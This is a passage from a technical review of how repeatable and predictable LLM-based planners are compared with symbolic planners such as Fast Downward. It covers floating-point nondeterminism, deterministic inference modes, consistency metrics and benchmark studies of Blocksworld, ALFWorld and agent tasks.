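The softmax formula explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens, a small change Δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of one of them by about p(1 − p)Δ. If Δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.991. When only one token is valid, such as the final "A" in "unstack C from A", a competent model should be nearly certain of it. Flips are more likely at tokens that choose between several reasonable actions, and these tokens determine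 what the plan does.

Small flip rates add up over a long answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) cites earlier measurements on five models in which between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped. If flips were independent, a rate of 0.3% would give a 120-token answer about a 30% chance of containing at least one, and a 2,000-token answer a chance above 99%. Most reasoning models write far more than 2,000 tokens on a hard planning task, so even with greedy decoding, their working will rarely be the same twice on an ordinary server. The final plans may still agree, but finding out how often they do requires tests that compare whole plans.

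The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that rounding differences barely changed in size between batches of 2 and batches of 64. The results probably depend on which routine the software picks for a particular combination of sizes. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, on texts of 384 tokens, about 54% of steps showed some difference with batches of 8 or 16, and none did with batches of 32. With texts of 512 tokens, there was no difference at any batch size tested. Someone who tests only at 512 tokens could therefore conclude that a system is deterministic and then see it vary in use.

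### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to add the numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the model's three kinds of operation that involve long sums. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of the routines.

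LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Its deterministic mode increased running time by 34% on average. In 50 trials with varying batches, the ordinary mode gave as many as 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave the same output. The deterministic mode also works above temperature 0. It computes random noise for each token from a seed, adds the noise to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A user can therefore sample many different plans and reproduce any of them. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and for experiments that others need to repeat, because it is slower.

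Higher precision also reduces variation in the output, but Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16. They therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it. Neither method guarantees identical output, because the order of addition still changes and the scores of two tokens can differ by less than the remaining rounding error.

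Since flips happen only at near-ties, another option is to recompute just the doubtful tokens in a fixed order. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe one such system, MarginGate, which had to recheck 18.56% of the steps of an 8-billion-parameter model to make its outputs repeatable.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty themselves tried to train models to have fewer near-ties. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the gap between the two highest scores was smaller than a margin m:

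penalty = max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ is the highest score and z₂ the second highest. They set m to twice the largest rounding effect they normally measured, because rounding could lower z₁ and raise z₂ at the same time. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same school mathematics problems, the penalty cut the number of flips by 35%. The share of answers that changed with the batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%.

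This remedy adds no computation when the model runs, but it lowered accuracy on the problems from 35.9% to 33.1%. It made flips rarer but did not rule them out, because some near-ties remained and the rounding differences were as large as before. The benefit also largely disappeared on text unlike the training data, and the trained models had at most about half a billion parameters. So the remedy is not yet a practical way to make a planner repeatable.

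People who use a model through a company's service cannot apply these remedies themselves and depend on the provider to offer a deterministic mode and accept slower or more expensive answers. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can choose the software, the precision and the batch size.

### Changes to a hosted model

Providers can also put a new version of a model behind the same name. OpenAI warns users that identical requests may give slightly different results over time, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*. To help with this, OpenAI has offered a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice when the system behind the model has changed, but even with both it promised only mostly consistent output.

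A changed model is a different system, so different output is not evidence that either version is non-deterministic. But a new version can affect users more than rounding does, because its scores may differ everywhere, including where the old version strongly favoured one option. A warehouse that tested a hosted planner in spring may be using a different version by autumn without having changed its own software. Recording the model version, settings and full prompt with every plan makes it easier to find out what changed.

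The prompt may also differ more than the user realises. Hydari and Iqbal point out that software built around a language model often adds retrieved documents, earlier messages, tool results or the current time to the prompt. If a robot's control program inserts fresh sensor readings, two requests that look the same to the operator may describe different starting states.

### When Fast Downward's plans change

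Fast Downward should return the same plan every time, given the same files, version, configuration and random seed, and enough time and memory. It chooses the next state by fixed rules, including for ties. Most of its arithmetic uses whole numbers, for which the order of addition makes no difference. Other people's planning tasks do not affect its calculations.

Some optional parts of the planner do make random choices, for example to explore states that the heuristic ranks low. These parts take a seed, so a user can repeat a run or vary it. The developers try to make clear which parts are random. In *Use RNG class in VariableOrderFinder* (silvan, 2021), a thread on the planner's issue tracker, one developer objects to showing users a seed option for components that are not random.

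Time limits can cause output to vary even without randomness. LAMA keeps looking for better plans until its time runs out, so a faster computer may find a better one. On the three-block task, a very short limit might leave a slow computer with the eight-step plan and a fast one with the six-step plan. Both would actually finish a task this small almost at once, but on large tasks their plans can differ.

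Other configurations run a series of different searches, each with its own share of the total time. Trappmann (2021), in *Newbe question about searches*, describes using one of these with a limit of ten hours. Some of the searches stopped without a solution and others ran out of time. The best plan found had 112 steps, although Trappmann knew of solutions with fewer than 80. A search that finds its plan just before its limit could run out of time on another run if the computer is busier. Fast Downward also checks the limit only after each complete search step, so a search does not stop at exactly the same moment every time.

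### Repeatable plans can be wrong

Determinism and soundness are separate properties. Fast Downward is still sound when a new random seed for every run makes it non-deterministic. Greedy decoding and batch-invariant arithmetic make a language model deterministic, but they don't make it sound. If "A" scores slightly higher than "B" after "pick up", and a later step picks up B from underneath A, the model will write the same invalid plan every time.

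Repeatability is still useful because an engineer can reproduce a failure and test whether a change fixes it. If a factory gives its planner exactly the same task every morning, someone can check the plan once and rely on it as long as nothing changes. But a correct plan for one task is little evidence that the planner will solve the next one, or even the same task with the blocks renamed, since different text produces different scores.

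Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic output is the wrong goal. In their view, a language model represents a distribution of possible answers, and fixing one answer hides the rest. Suppose a model writes a valid plan for a task in 60% of sampled runs. Greedy decoding would make it succeed every time or fail every time, and neither result would show how uncertain the model is. Joshi and colleagues also report that rare dangerous outputs appear only when testers sample many answers and vary the prompt. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning and take a vote also get worse when those lines cannot differ.

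These arguments are mostly against greedy decoding, and accepting them is compatible with wanting repeatable arithmetic. With SGLang's deterministic mode, a tester can use 100 seeds to see how a model's plans vary, then rerun the seed that produced a failed plan. Variation also helps when a checker rejects the first plan, because a new sample may be valid, whereas a deterministic model with the same prompt and settings will return the rejected plan again.

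## How much the plans differ from run to run

Two runs of a planner on the same task can agree or differ at four levels:

1. Text: both outputs are the same word for word, including any reasoning.
2. Action sequence: both plans contain the same actions in the same order.
3. Resulting state: both plans end in the same state when someone executes them.
4. Success or failure: both plans are valid, or neither is.

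If two runs agree at one level, they also agree at every level further down the list. Identical texts contain identical plans, and in classical planning identical plans lead to the same state or fail at the same inapplicable action. But runs that differ at one level can still agree further down. The six-step and eight-step plans for the three-block task differ in their actions and text, but both are valid and end with A on B, B on C and C on the table.

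With a looser goal, even successful runs can end in different states. If the goal were only to have A on B, the six-step plan would still work, but so would a four-step plan that puts C on the table and then A on B. B would end up on C after the six-step plan and on the table after the four-step plan, which matters if another task starts from that state.

Edit distance, a common measure of how much two action sequences differ, is the smallest number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. Deleting two actions turns the eight-step plan into the six-step plan, so their normalised distance is 2/8 = 0.25.

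Two plans can be a small distance apart even if one of them fails. If "pick up B" replaces the first action of the six-step plan, the distance is only 1/6, or about 0.17, but the new plan fails at its second step because the hand is not holding C. This invalid plan is closer to the six-step plan than the valid eight-step plan is.

Plans written in free text need a looser comparison. *IntentCUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer for a user, ran planning five times on each of 286 test cases. It converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and counted part of a plan as consistent if the embeddings from all five runs were nearly the same. This test suits office tasks but could be too lenient for Blocksworld, where "pick up A" and "pick up B" are similar sentences with very different consequences.

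### Measures of repeated success

Suppose a planner has a probability p of producing a valid plan for a certain task, and its runs are independent. Two measures describe what happens over k runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a planner succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is 99.999999%, while pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Someone who can check plans and ask for new ones cares mostly about pass@k. If a robot gets a new plan for each of eight shifts and executes it unchecked, the chance of eight shifts without a failure is pass^8.

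Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure called outcome consistency. The variance of an outcome that is either success or failure is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A planner that succeeds half the time scores 0 for outcome consistency, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. A planner that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues. If it failed them all again on every rerun, it would also score 1. Outcome consistency is therefore informative only alongside the success rate.

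Researchers have to estimate p from a few runs, which biases the score upwards. With five runs, the success rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the score for a single task can never be 0. A planner with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, measures consistency only on tasks that an agent solves at least once, so that constant failure isn't rewarded. In its example, an agent attempts three tasks five times each, solving one of them twice and the other two never. The agent has achieved one task in three, and its consistency on that task is 40%. Outcome consistency for the same results would be 0.68, because the two tasks that always fail each get a perfect score.

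### Ten household tasks, ten runs each

In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) measured how repeatable LLM planning is and whether symbolic methods improve it. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home in which a planner receives instructions such as "put a bowl in the microwave". They randomly chose ten of its 134 validation tasks and ran each ten times, with the same objects in the same places.

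The study compared three systems. In the simplest, the LLM works alone, alternating between reasoning and choosing its next action. The second adds software that checks the preconditions of each proposed action against a PDDL domain model. If the action is not yet possible, the software tries to make it possible, for example by opening a closed cupboard first. The full system also has a symbolic planner. The LLM translates the instruction into a PDDL goal, and before every action the symbolic planner searches for a complete plan that reaches that goal.

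The table gives the average success rate, with the standard deviation in brackets. Byrd and colleagues calculated the standard deviation over the ten runs of each task, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and then averaged it over the ten tasks.

| Model | LLM alone | With precondition checking | With symbolic planner added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.15 (0.16) | 0.32 (0.32) |
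| Llama 8B | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.32 (0.22) | 0.77 (0.39) |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 (0.24) | 0.71 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.13) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 (0.39) | 0.78 (0.23) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 (0.31) | 0.94 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.00) |

GPT-4o alone succeeded in 60% of its runs, and the standard deviation was 0.31. It would have been 0 if GPT-4o had solved the same six tasks every time, and about 0.5 if it had had a 60% chance on every task. GPT-4o was therefore fairly steady on some tasks and erratic on others. Precondition checking removed most of this variation, and adding the symbolic planner removed all of it.

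The two smallest models became less consistent with each addition. Llama 3B alone failed in 97% of its runs, so its results were very consistent. With the additions it succeeded more often, and its outcomes varied more. Byrd and colleagues point out that this is probably still an improvement, since few people would prefer a planner that almost always fails.

Token use also became steadier. GPT-4o-mini used an average of 33,900 tokens per run on its own, with a standard deviation of 16,200, and 1,700 in the full system, with a standard deviation of 100. But precondition checking alone made the number of steps GPT-4o took more variable, raising the standard deviation from 6.7 to 9.0. When token use and step counts vary, it is hard to budget for a cloud model or to predict when a robot will finish and need charging.

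Much of the gain came from using symbolic search to plan. Across all 134 tasks with GPT-4o, the symbolic planner found a complete plan for 94% and supplied 77% of the actions. This worked because a PDDL model could describe most of ALFWorld. The researchers also wrote 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" action, and there the symbolic planner supplied only 6% of the actions. They did not measure repeatability on those tasks, so the full system may be less consistent on them.

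The perfect score also comes from a small sample. On the full set of 134 tasks, the system with GPT-4o succeeded 98.5% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better on their own. The pattern for weak and strong models should still hold more widely because, mathematically, outcomes vary most when success is about as likely as failure. As a weak planner improves, its results therefore tend to become less consistent before they become more consistent.

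### Repeated runs on PDDL tasks

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues further trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on the valid plans it wrote, and repeated the process for five generations. They ran each generation three times on 3,000 PDDL tasks, 1,000 each from Blocksworld, Rovers and Sokoban. They measured the average number of tasks solved and the number solved in all three runs, which they call unanimous@3.

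In Blocksworld, the average number of tasks solved rose from 52 to 154. The number of tasks solved in all three runs was highest in the fifth generation in every domain, so the gains were not just luck. The averages varied slightly between the later generations, which the researchers attributed to chance in sampling.

The Blocksworld totals also suggest that training turned a model that solved scattered tasks by luck into one that solved largely the same tasks each time, though three runs allow only a rough estimate. If the fifth generation had had the same 15.4% chance of solving each of the 1,000 tasks, its totals would typically have varied by about 11 tasks between runs, but the reported variation was 2.9. The original model's totals varied by 6.3, close to the 7 expected from chance alone.

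Stronger models can succeed consistently on some tasks. In Cheng and Ling's sliding-puzzle experiment, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle in all three runs, though their sequences of moves may have differed from one run to the next.

Variation can also appear when an LLM writes a planning program instead of a plan. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) had models write five programs for each of 15 kinds of task and measured how many tasks each program solved. For mazes, the success rate of programs that Astra wrote directly had a standard deviation of 0.45, which is what would result if four programs solved every maze and the fifth solved none. For Sokoban it was 0. The paper's own method for building programs showed no variation on 14 of the 15 kinds of task. A program's success on one task is therefore good evidence that it will solve the next, but poor evidence of how well another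 program by the same model will do.

### Same actions, different order

Most of the evidence about action sequences comes from general tests of agents, which look up information, use software tools and talk to customers. Planning is only part of this work, so the results also depend on whether the agents read web pages correctly and understand what customers want.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent handles bookings and refunds for an airline. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it, so the variation in those models came from numerical causes such as rounding, not from deliberate sampling. They warn that agents may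 be less reliable at the higher temperatures people often use.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. A model that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years of releases, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions that agents took across runs. One measure is based only on how often each type of action occurs, and the other on normalised edit distance, which also depends on the order of the actions. The agents scored substantially higher on the first, so they tended to use the same mixture of actions each time but in a different order.

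Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined the choice of tool separately from the details passed to it. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender. Each model ran each task ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request, so any variation came from the models.

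The sequence of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical. The arguments, details such as the search words or the date of a meeting, averaged only 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages to the user matched exactly. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. The similarity of the arguments was 0.52 for vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clearer tasks.

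Models were correct less often on tasks where their tool sequences varied more from run to run. When a model's sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to correctness, and many of those differences were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice".

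The link between sequence and correctness results partly from the scoring, because Yagubyan counted a run as wrong if it omitted a necessary tool. The correlation is also moderate (0.32), so a steady sequence is only a weak sign that a run is correct.

The finding that arguments matter little does not carry over to Blocksworld. Without the names of the blocks, the valid six-step plan and the invalid plan from the earlier table are the same sequence of unstack, put down, pick up, stack, pick up, stack. Their tool sequences would have a similarity of 1, while Yagubyan's measure would give their arguments a similarity of about 0.33, since only the first two steps name the same blocks. One plan succeeds and the other fails solely because of their arguments. Repeated-run tests of planners therefore need to compare whole actions, including the objects involved, and check validity separately.

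### Stable averages, unstable tasks

Another planning benchmark, *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), seems to show much less variation. It tested ten models on 307 household problems with hidden constraints. For example, a model may have to remove the wrinkles from a suit without knowing that the home has no iron. When a plan breaks a constraint, the model learns about it and has to plan again. Unlike in PDDL benchmarks, other LLMs judge the plans, which may add some variation.

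The three GPT-5 models do not let users set the temperature, so Liu and colleagues ran each one three times and averaged the results. Accuracy varied by no more than 3% between runs. Liu and colleagues also tested three other models at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 43.3%, 42.3% and 43.8%. For each of these models, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the share of plans that met all the constraints changed by at most 3.1 points.

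These results support what Liu and colleagues use them for, which is to show that the ranking of the models does not depend on a lucky run or a particular temperature. They do not show that the models solve the same problems each time. Consider two imaginary planners with 100 tasks each:

| | Solves the same 60 tasks every time | Has a 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
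| Typical variation of one run's success rate | 0 points | 4.9 points |
| Tasks solved in all of five runs | 60 | about 8 |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 60 | about 99 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The two planners have the same average, but engineers need to handle their failures differently. An engineer can find the 40 tasks that the first planner fails and give them to another system. The second planner may fail any task on any run, though running it again usually helps.

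Averages also become steadier as the number of tasks grows, because lucky and unlucky outcomes cancel out. GPT-5, the best model in AdaPlanBench, had an accuracy of 67.75%. If it had exactly that chance of solving each of the 307 problems, its accuracy would still vary by only about 2.7 percentage points between runs. So the observed variation of up to 3% is no larger than one would expect if every outcome were random in this way. The model could also have been much more consistent on each problem, and only results for individual tasks could show which was the case. Similarly, a change in temperature could leave the average the same by helping on some problems and hurting on as many others.

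### Benchmarks that run each task once

Rabanser and colleagues note that agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run. Planning benchmarks often do the same. In the comparison of 360 PDDL tasks, each model had one attempt per task. In AdaPlanBench, only the GPT-5 models were run repeatedly at fixed settings. Debnath and colleagues used five random seeds to train their programs for predicting task difficulty, but they report only one success rate for the LLM planner at each level of renaming.

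A single attempt per task is enough to reveal large differences between planners, but it is less useful for small ones, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead over the symbolic planner Scorpion Maidu. Gemini solved between 15 of 45 tasks (in Sokoban) and all 45 (in Spanner). If it had the same chance of solving every task within a domain, its total of 245 would typically vary by about eight tasks from run to run, and it could fall behind on an unlucky run. If it instead solves the same tasks every time, it will keep its lead on this set of tasks.

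Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks when the names were meaningless. By the same calculation, chance could typically shift the difference between two runs by about 11 tasks, so it might account for much of this drop. It cannot plausibly account for GPT-5's drop of 53 tasks.

Repeating the runs would sometimes be affordable. GPT-5's answers to the 360 tasks cost about $100, so five attempts at each would cost about $500. Publishing the result of every attempt would let readers calculate pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency, and publishing the plans too would let them measure how much the action sequences vary.

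## Foreseeing which tasks a planner will fail on

A planner is predictable to the extent that someone can tell beforehand whether and how it will fail on a task. A planner can be consistent without being predictable. The planner in the earlier example solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every run, but if nobody knows what the other 40 have in common, an engineer can only estimate that it has about a 60% chance of solving a new task. To predict better, the engineer needs either a visible feature of the task that correlates with failure, such as its size, or a reliable warning from the planner.

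### When a symbolic planner runs out of time

A symbolic planner with a complete configuration fails on a solvable task only when it runs out of time or memory, so predicting whether it will fail means predicting how large the search will be.

Within one domain, the size of the task is a good guide. Debnath and colleagues ran A\* on 60 Blocksworld tasks and compared the number of states it expanded with features of the tasks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the number of objects and the number of states expanded was 0.92. It was 0.79 on 60 other tasks from a disguised version of Blocksworld. All these tasks were small, with at most eight blocks.

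Size is a much worse guide across domains. In the comparison of 360 tasks, LAMA solved elevator tasks with plans of more than 1,000 steps, but in Spanner it solved no task that needed more than 21 steps. Someone who understands LAMA's heuristic could have foreseen this, because the heuristic is likely to mislead the search in domains where actions use up something the planner cannot replace.

Even with a good understanding of the domain, the exact run time is hard to predict because search can grow exponentially. Suppose a heuristic gives no guidance for a stretch of steps, with two options at each step, and the planner expands a million states per second. Searching the whole stretch takes about four and a half minutes if it is 28 steps long, and about 18 minutes if it is 30. With a five-minute limit, the planner would finish the first search but not the second.

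*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 with two symbolic planners, Fast Downward and OPTIC, on 48 tasks each from Blocksworld and Grippers (a domain about robots carrying objects between rooms), with a time limit of 300 seconds. The tasks were deliberately hard for symbolic planners. Fast Downward solved 13 Blocksworld tasks and 7 Grippers tasks, with average run times of 218.4 and 255.8 seconds. The averages would be almost the same if every solved task had taken no time and every unsolved task the full 300 seconds. So Fast Downward apparently solved a task almost at once or not at all, and a user would have seen few slow successes as a sign that tasks were becoming too hard for it.

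OPTIC solved 22 and 31 tasks, so results from one symbolic planner don't reliably predict those from another. GPT-5.2 solved all 96 tasks in an average of about 102 seconds. Configuration also matters greatly for Fast Downward, since an optimal search usually runs out of time on much smaller tasks than LAMA does.

The order in which a task file lists actions or objects can matter too. Suppose four blocks, A, B, C and D, are on the table and the goal is to have A on B and C on D. The heuristic rates picking up A and picking up C equally, so the planner breaks the tie by a fixed rule, which may depend on that order. Here either choice works. On a large task, one of two equally rated states may lead quickly to the goal and the other into a region with millions of useless states.

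Howe and Dahlman (2002) found in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* that such minor differences in notation can affect performance, contrary to the usual assumption. For *On the Effective Configuration of Planning Domain Models*, Vallati, Hutter and colleagues (2015) wrote a program that looks for a good order for the contents of a domain file. In tests with six planners and seven domains, the order had a large effect on performance. The meaning of the names does not affect a symbolic planner, but their arrangement can. Rearranging the file can prevent the planner from finding a plan, but any plan it does return is still valid.

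### Plan length and compounding errors

A common argument about LLM planners is that small errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, a plan of n steps is valid with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 10-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step plan about 37% of the time. If LLMs failed this way, plan length would be an excellent predictor of failure.

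The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every step is equally risky and that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and makes a mistake at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is also 99%, but it succeeds on 57% of 100-step tasks and 50% of 500-step tasks, where the simple formula gives 37% and less than 1%. For this model, knowing which half a task belongs to is far more useful for predicting success than knowing the task's length.

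Real errors do seem to cluster in this way. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used tasks whose shortest plans have 2 to 63 actions, and they call length a poor proxy for difficulty. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, a long plan repeats one simple pattern, while a short Blocksworld plan can require careful reasoning about goals that interfere with each other. A reasoning model can also notice and correct a mistake before writing the plan, so an error need not make the plan fail.

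The assumed 99% accuracy per move is also out of date, at least for the best models on some tasks. In the sliding-puzzle experiment described earlier, Astra's 240 plans for the harder puzzles were all valid. They averaged roughly 126 moves, or about 30,000 in total. At 99% accuracy per move, only 28% of plans that long would be valid. With no errors in 30,000 moves, the error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, and at that rate a 100-move plan would succeed 99% of the time. Corrêa and colleagues found valid plans of more than 500 steps, which also suggests that accuracy can exceed 99%.

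The argument is a good reason to measure a model's error rate on longer tasks in its intended domain, but it does not establish what that rate is. A rate measured in Blocksworld may be useless for predicting failures in Rovers.

### Difficult structure and unfamiliar names

Debnath and colleagues asked whether one can estimate how hard a task is without solving it, and whether LLMs fail on the tasks estimated to be hard. They measure structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which does not depend on the names used in the task.

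The best estimate came from an old heuristic, h_add. Debnath and colleagues compute it by giving each goal fact a level, which is the number of rounds of actions needed to reach it if facts never become false, and then adding up the levels. In the three-block task, the planner can lift C off A and pick up B in the first round. In the second, it can pick up A and stack B on C, so "B on C" has level 2. In the third, it can stack A on B, so "A on B" has level 3. The estimated plan length is 2 + 3 = 5, and the true length is 6.

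On three test domains, h_add had an average correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan. Counting the goal facts gave 0.80, and counting the objects gave 0.66. A neural network that the researchers designed for the purpose reached 0.40. Qwen 2.5-72B, an LLM, reached 0.83 after seeing 20 examples from other domains. These figures cover only tasks that a small breadth-first search could solve, with plans of at most 12 steps, so the estimates may be worse for long tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

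However, structural difficulty does not fully predict which tasks an LLM will fail on. In the renaming experiment described earlier, Qwen's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0% although every structural measure stayed the same.

With only 40 tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for the two figures are 52–80% and 26–55%. In a separate test, Qwen did slightly better on disguised Blocksworld (35%) than on the ordinary version (30%), while a smaller Qwen model fell from 40% on the ordinary version to 0% on the disguised one. That test used different tasks for the two versions, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment that renamed the same tasks. All four models tested also failed on every Logistics task, although h_add estimated plan length best in that domain.

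Corrêa and colleagues' results with random names suggest that this weakness is shrinking in the best models. Someone using an older or smaller model would still benefit from testing it with the names their own warehouse or factory uses.

Ordinary rewording can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five variations of each task in their agent tests, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of quick typing. They divided each model's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks in τ-bench, but several lost a lot on the open-ended research tasks in GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas a similar misreading on the web can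 start the agent on an entirely different search.

Surprisingly, the same agents coped well when the researchers simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of tool calls. Models seem to recover more easily from an obvious error message than from a misunderstanding they have not noticed.

The ratio probably understates how unpredictable rewording makes an agent. If a new wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve, but also solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is 1 even though the outcome has changed on 20 tasks.

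### Tasks unlike the training data

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on tasks from ten planning domains, with each task paired with a valid plan. The model solved 82.9% of 1,000 new tasks from the same domains, but none of 500 tasks from two domains it had not trained on.

The kind of failure changed too. In the unfamiliar domains, the model mostly wrote correct PDDL and broke preconditions relatively rarely, but its plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It had apparently learned how actions work in general, but not how to choose useful ones in a new domain.

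Even within the ten familiar domains, the results are hard to explain. The model solved every Spanner task in the test but only 16% of the tasks in Satellite. Belcamino and colleagues also trained two variants, one on tasks with meaningless names that changed from task to task, and one on plans in a more compact format, without step numbers, brackets or an end marker:

| Valid plans (%) | Standard | Meaningless names | Compact format |
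|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Average of all ten domains | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 |

One could reasonably have predicted that meaningless names would hurt performance. Few people would have predicted that they would ruin it on Maintenance and leave it unharmed on Blocksworld, or that removing some punctuation would do the opposite. The software almost always picked the most probable token, so the model would probably fail on much the same tasks if someone ran it again, even though those failures were hard to predict beforehand.

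A third variant also used the compact format, but the researchers trained it to imitate example plans for only one round, then rewarded it for plans that passed a validator. It solved 92% of the Blocksworld tasks, compared with 4% for the variant that imitated compact plans for all three rounds. It too solved no tasks in the unfamiliar domains.

The study used one small model, one run per task and only two unfamiliar domains, so it does not show that large models fail in the same way. Users of a large hosted model rarely know what was in its training data, so it is hard for them to tell which domains are unfamiliar to it. However, an engineer can invent a domain, or change the rules of a known one, and see how much the success rate falls.

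### How plans fail, and tasks with no solution

The most detailed account of where LLM plans go wrong comes from Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. They wrote 50 tasks in five domains, with eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones in each. Three domains were standard (Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics). The other two (assigning network traffic to servers and hospital patients to beds) were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

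The experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all older models that do not write out long reasoning by default. In 1,200 episodes, a model had to write a complete plan in advance, using one of six prompting strategies. In another 600, it acted step by step in a simulation, using one of three agent designs, and could check the current state at any time. An inapplicable action ended the episode.

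The best combination of model and prompt for writing plans in advance was GPT-4o prompted to think step by step, which solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks. Inapplicable actions were the most common fault and appeared in 89% of the failed plans. Plans that ran to the end but missed the goal were much rarer, and only 1.3% of the outputs were malformed. For models like these, it is therefore much easier to predict how a plan will fail than whether it will fail.

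The best agent acting step by step solved only 40% of the solvable tasks, even though acting this way should have been easier. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that such an agent can do at least as well as the same model planning in advance, because it can always read the task, work out a complete plan and then carry it out. Checking the state once would have exposed most of the fatal mistakes, but the agents checked it before only 7.3% of their actions and never checked it in 58% of the episodes in which they acted.

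The choice of model predicted success better than the choice of prompting strategy. Average success in advance planning ranged from 17% to 61% across models and from 28% to 48% across strategies. The most elaborate strategy, Tree of Thoughts, has a model propose and score several partial plans. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered success for three of the four models. With 40 solvable tasks and one run each, only large effects were detectable, and no difference between strategies was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

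The models did worst on the unsolvable tasks. One of these asked for a circular tower of blocks, and another required a delivery in a city that had lost its only truck. Only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%) ended with the model recognising that there was no solution, and 13 of those came from a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick anything up. The models wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 episodes. Their reports that a task was impossible were therefore almost always right, but getting a plan from them was hardly any evidence that a solution existed.

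Reasoning models do better, but they also make new mistakes. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, OpenAI's o1-preview correctly identified 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. When the tasks used random names, it also wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones as impossible.

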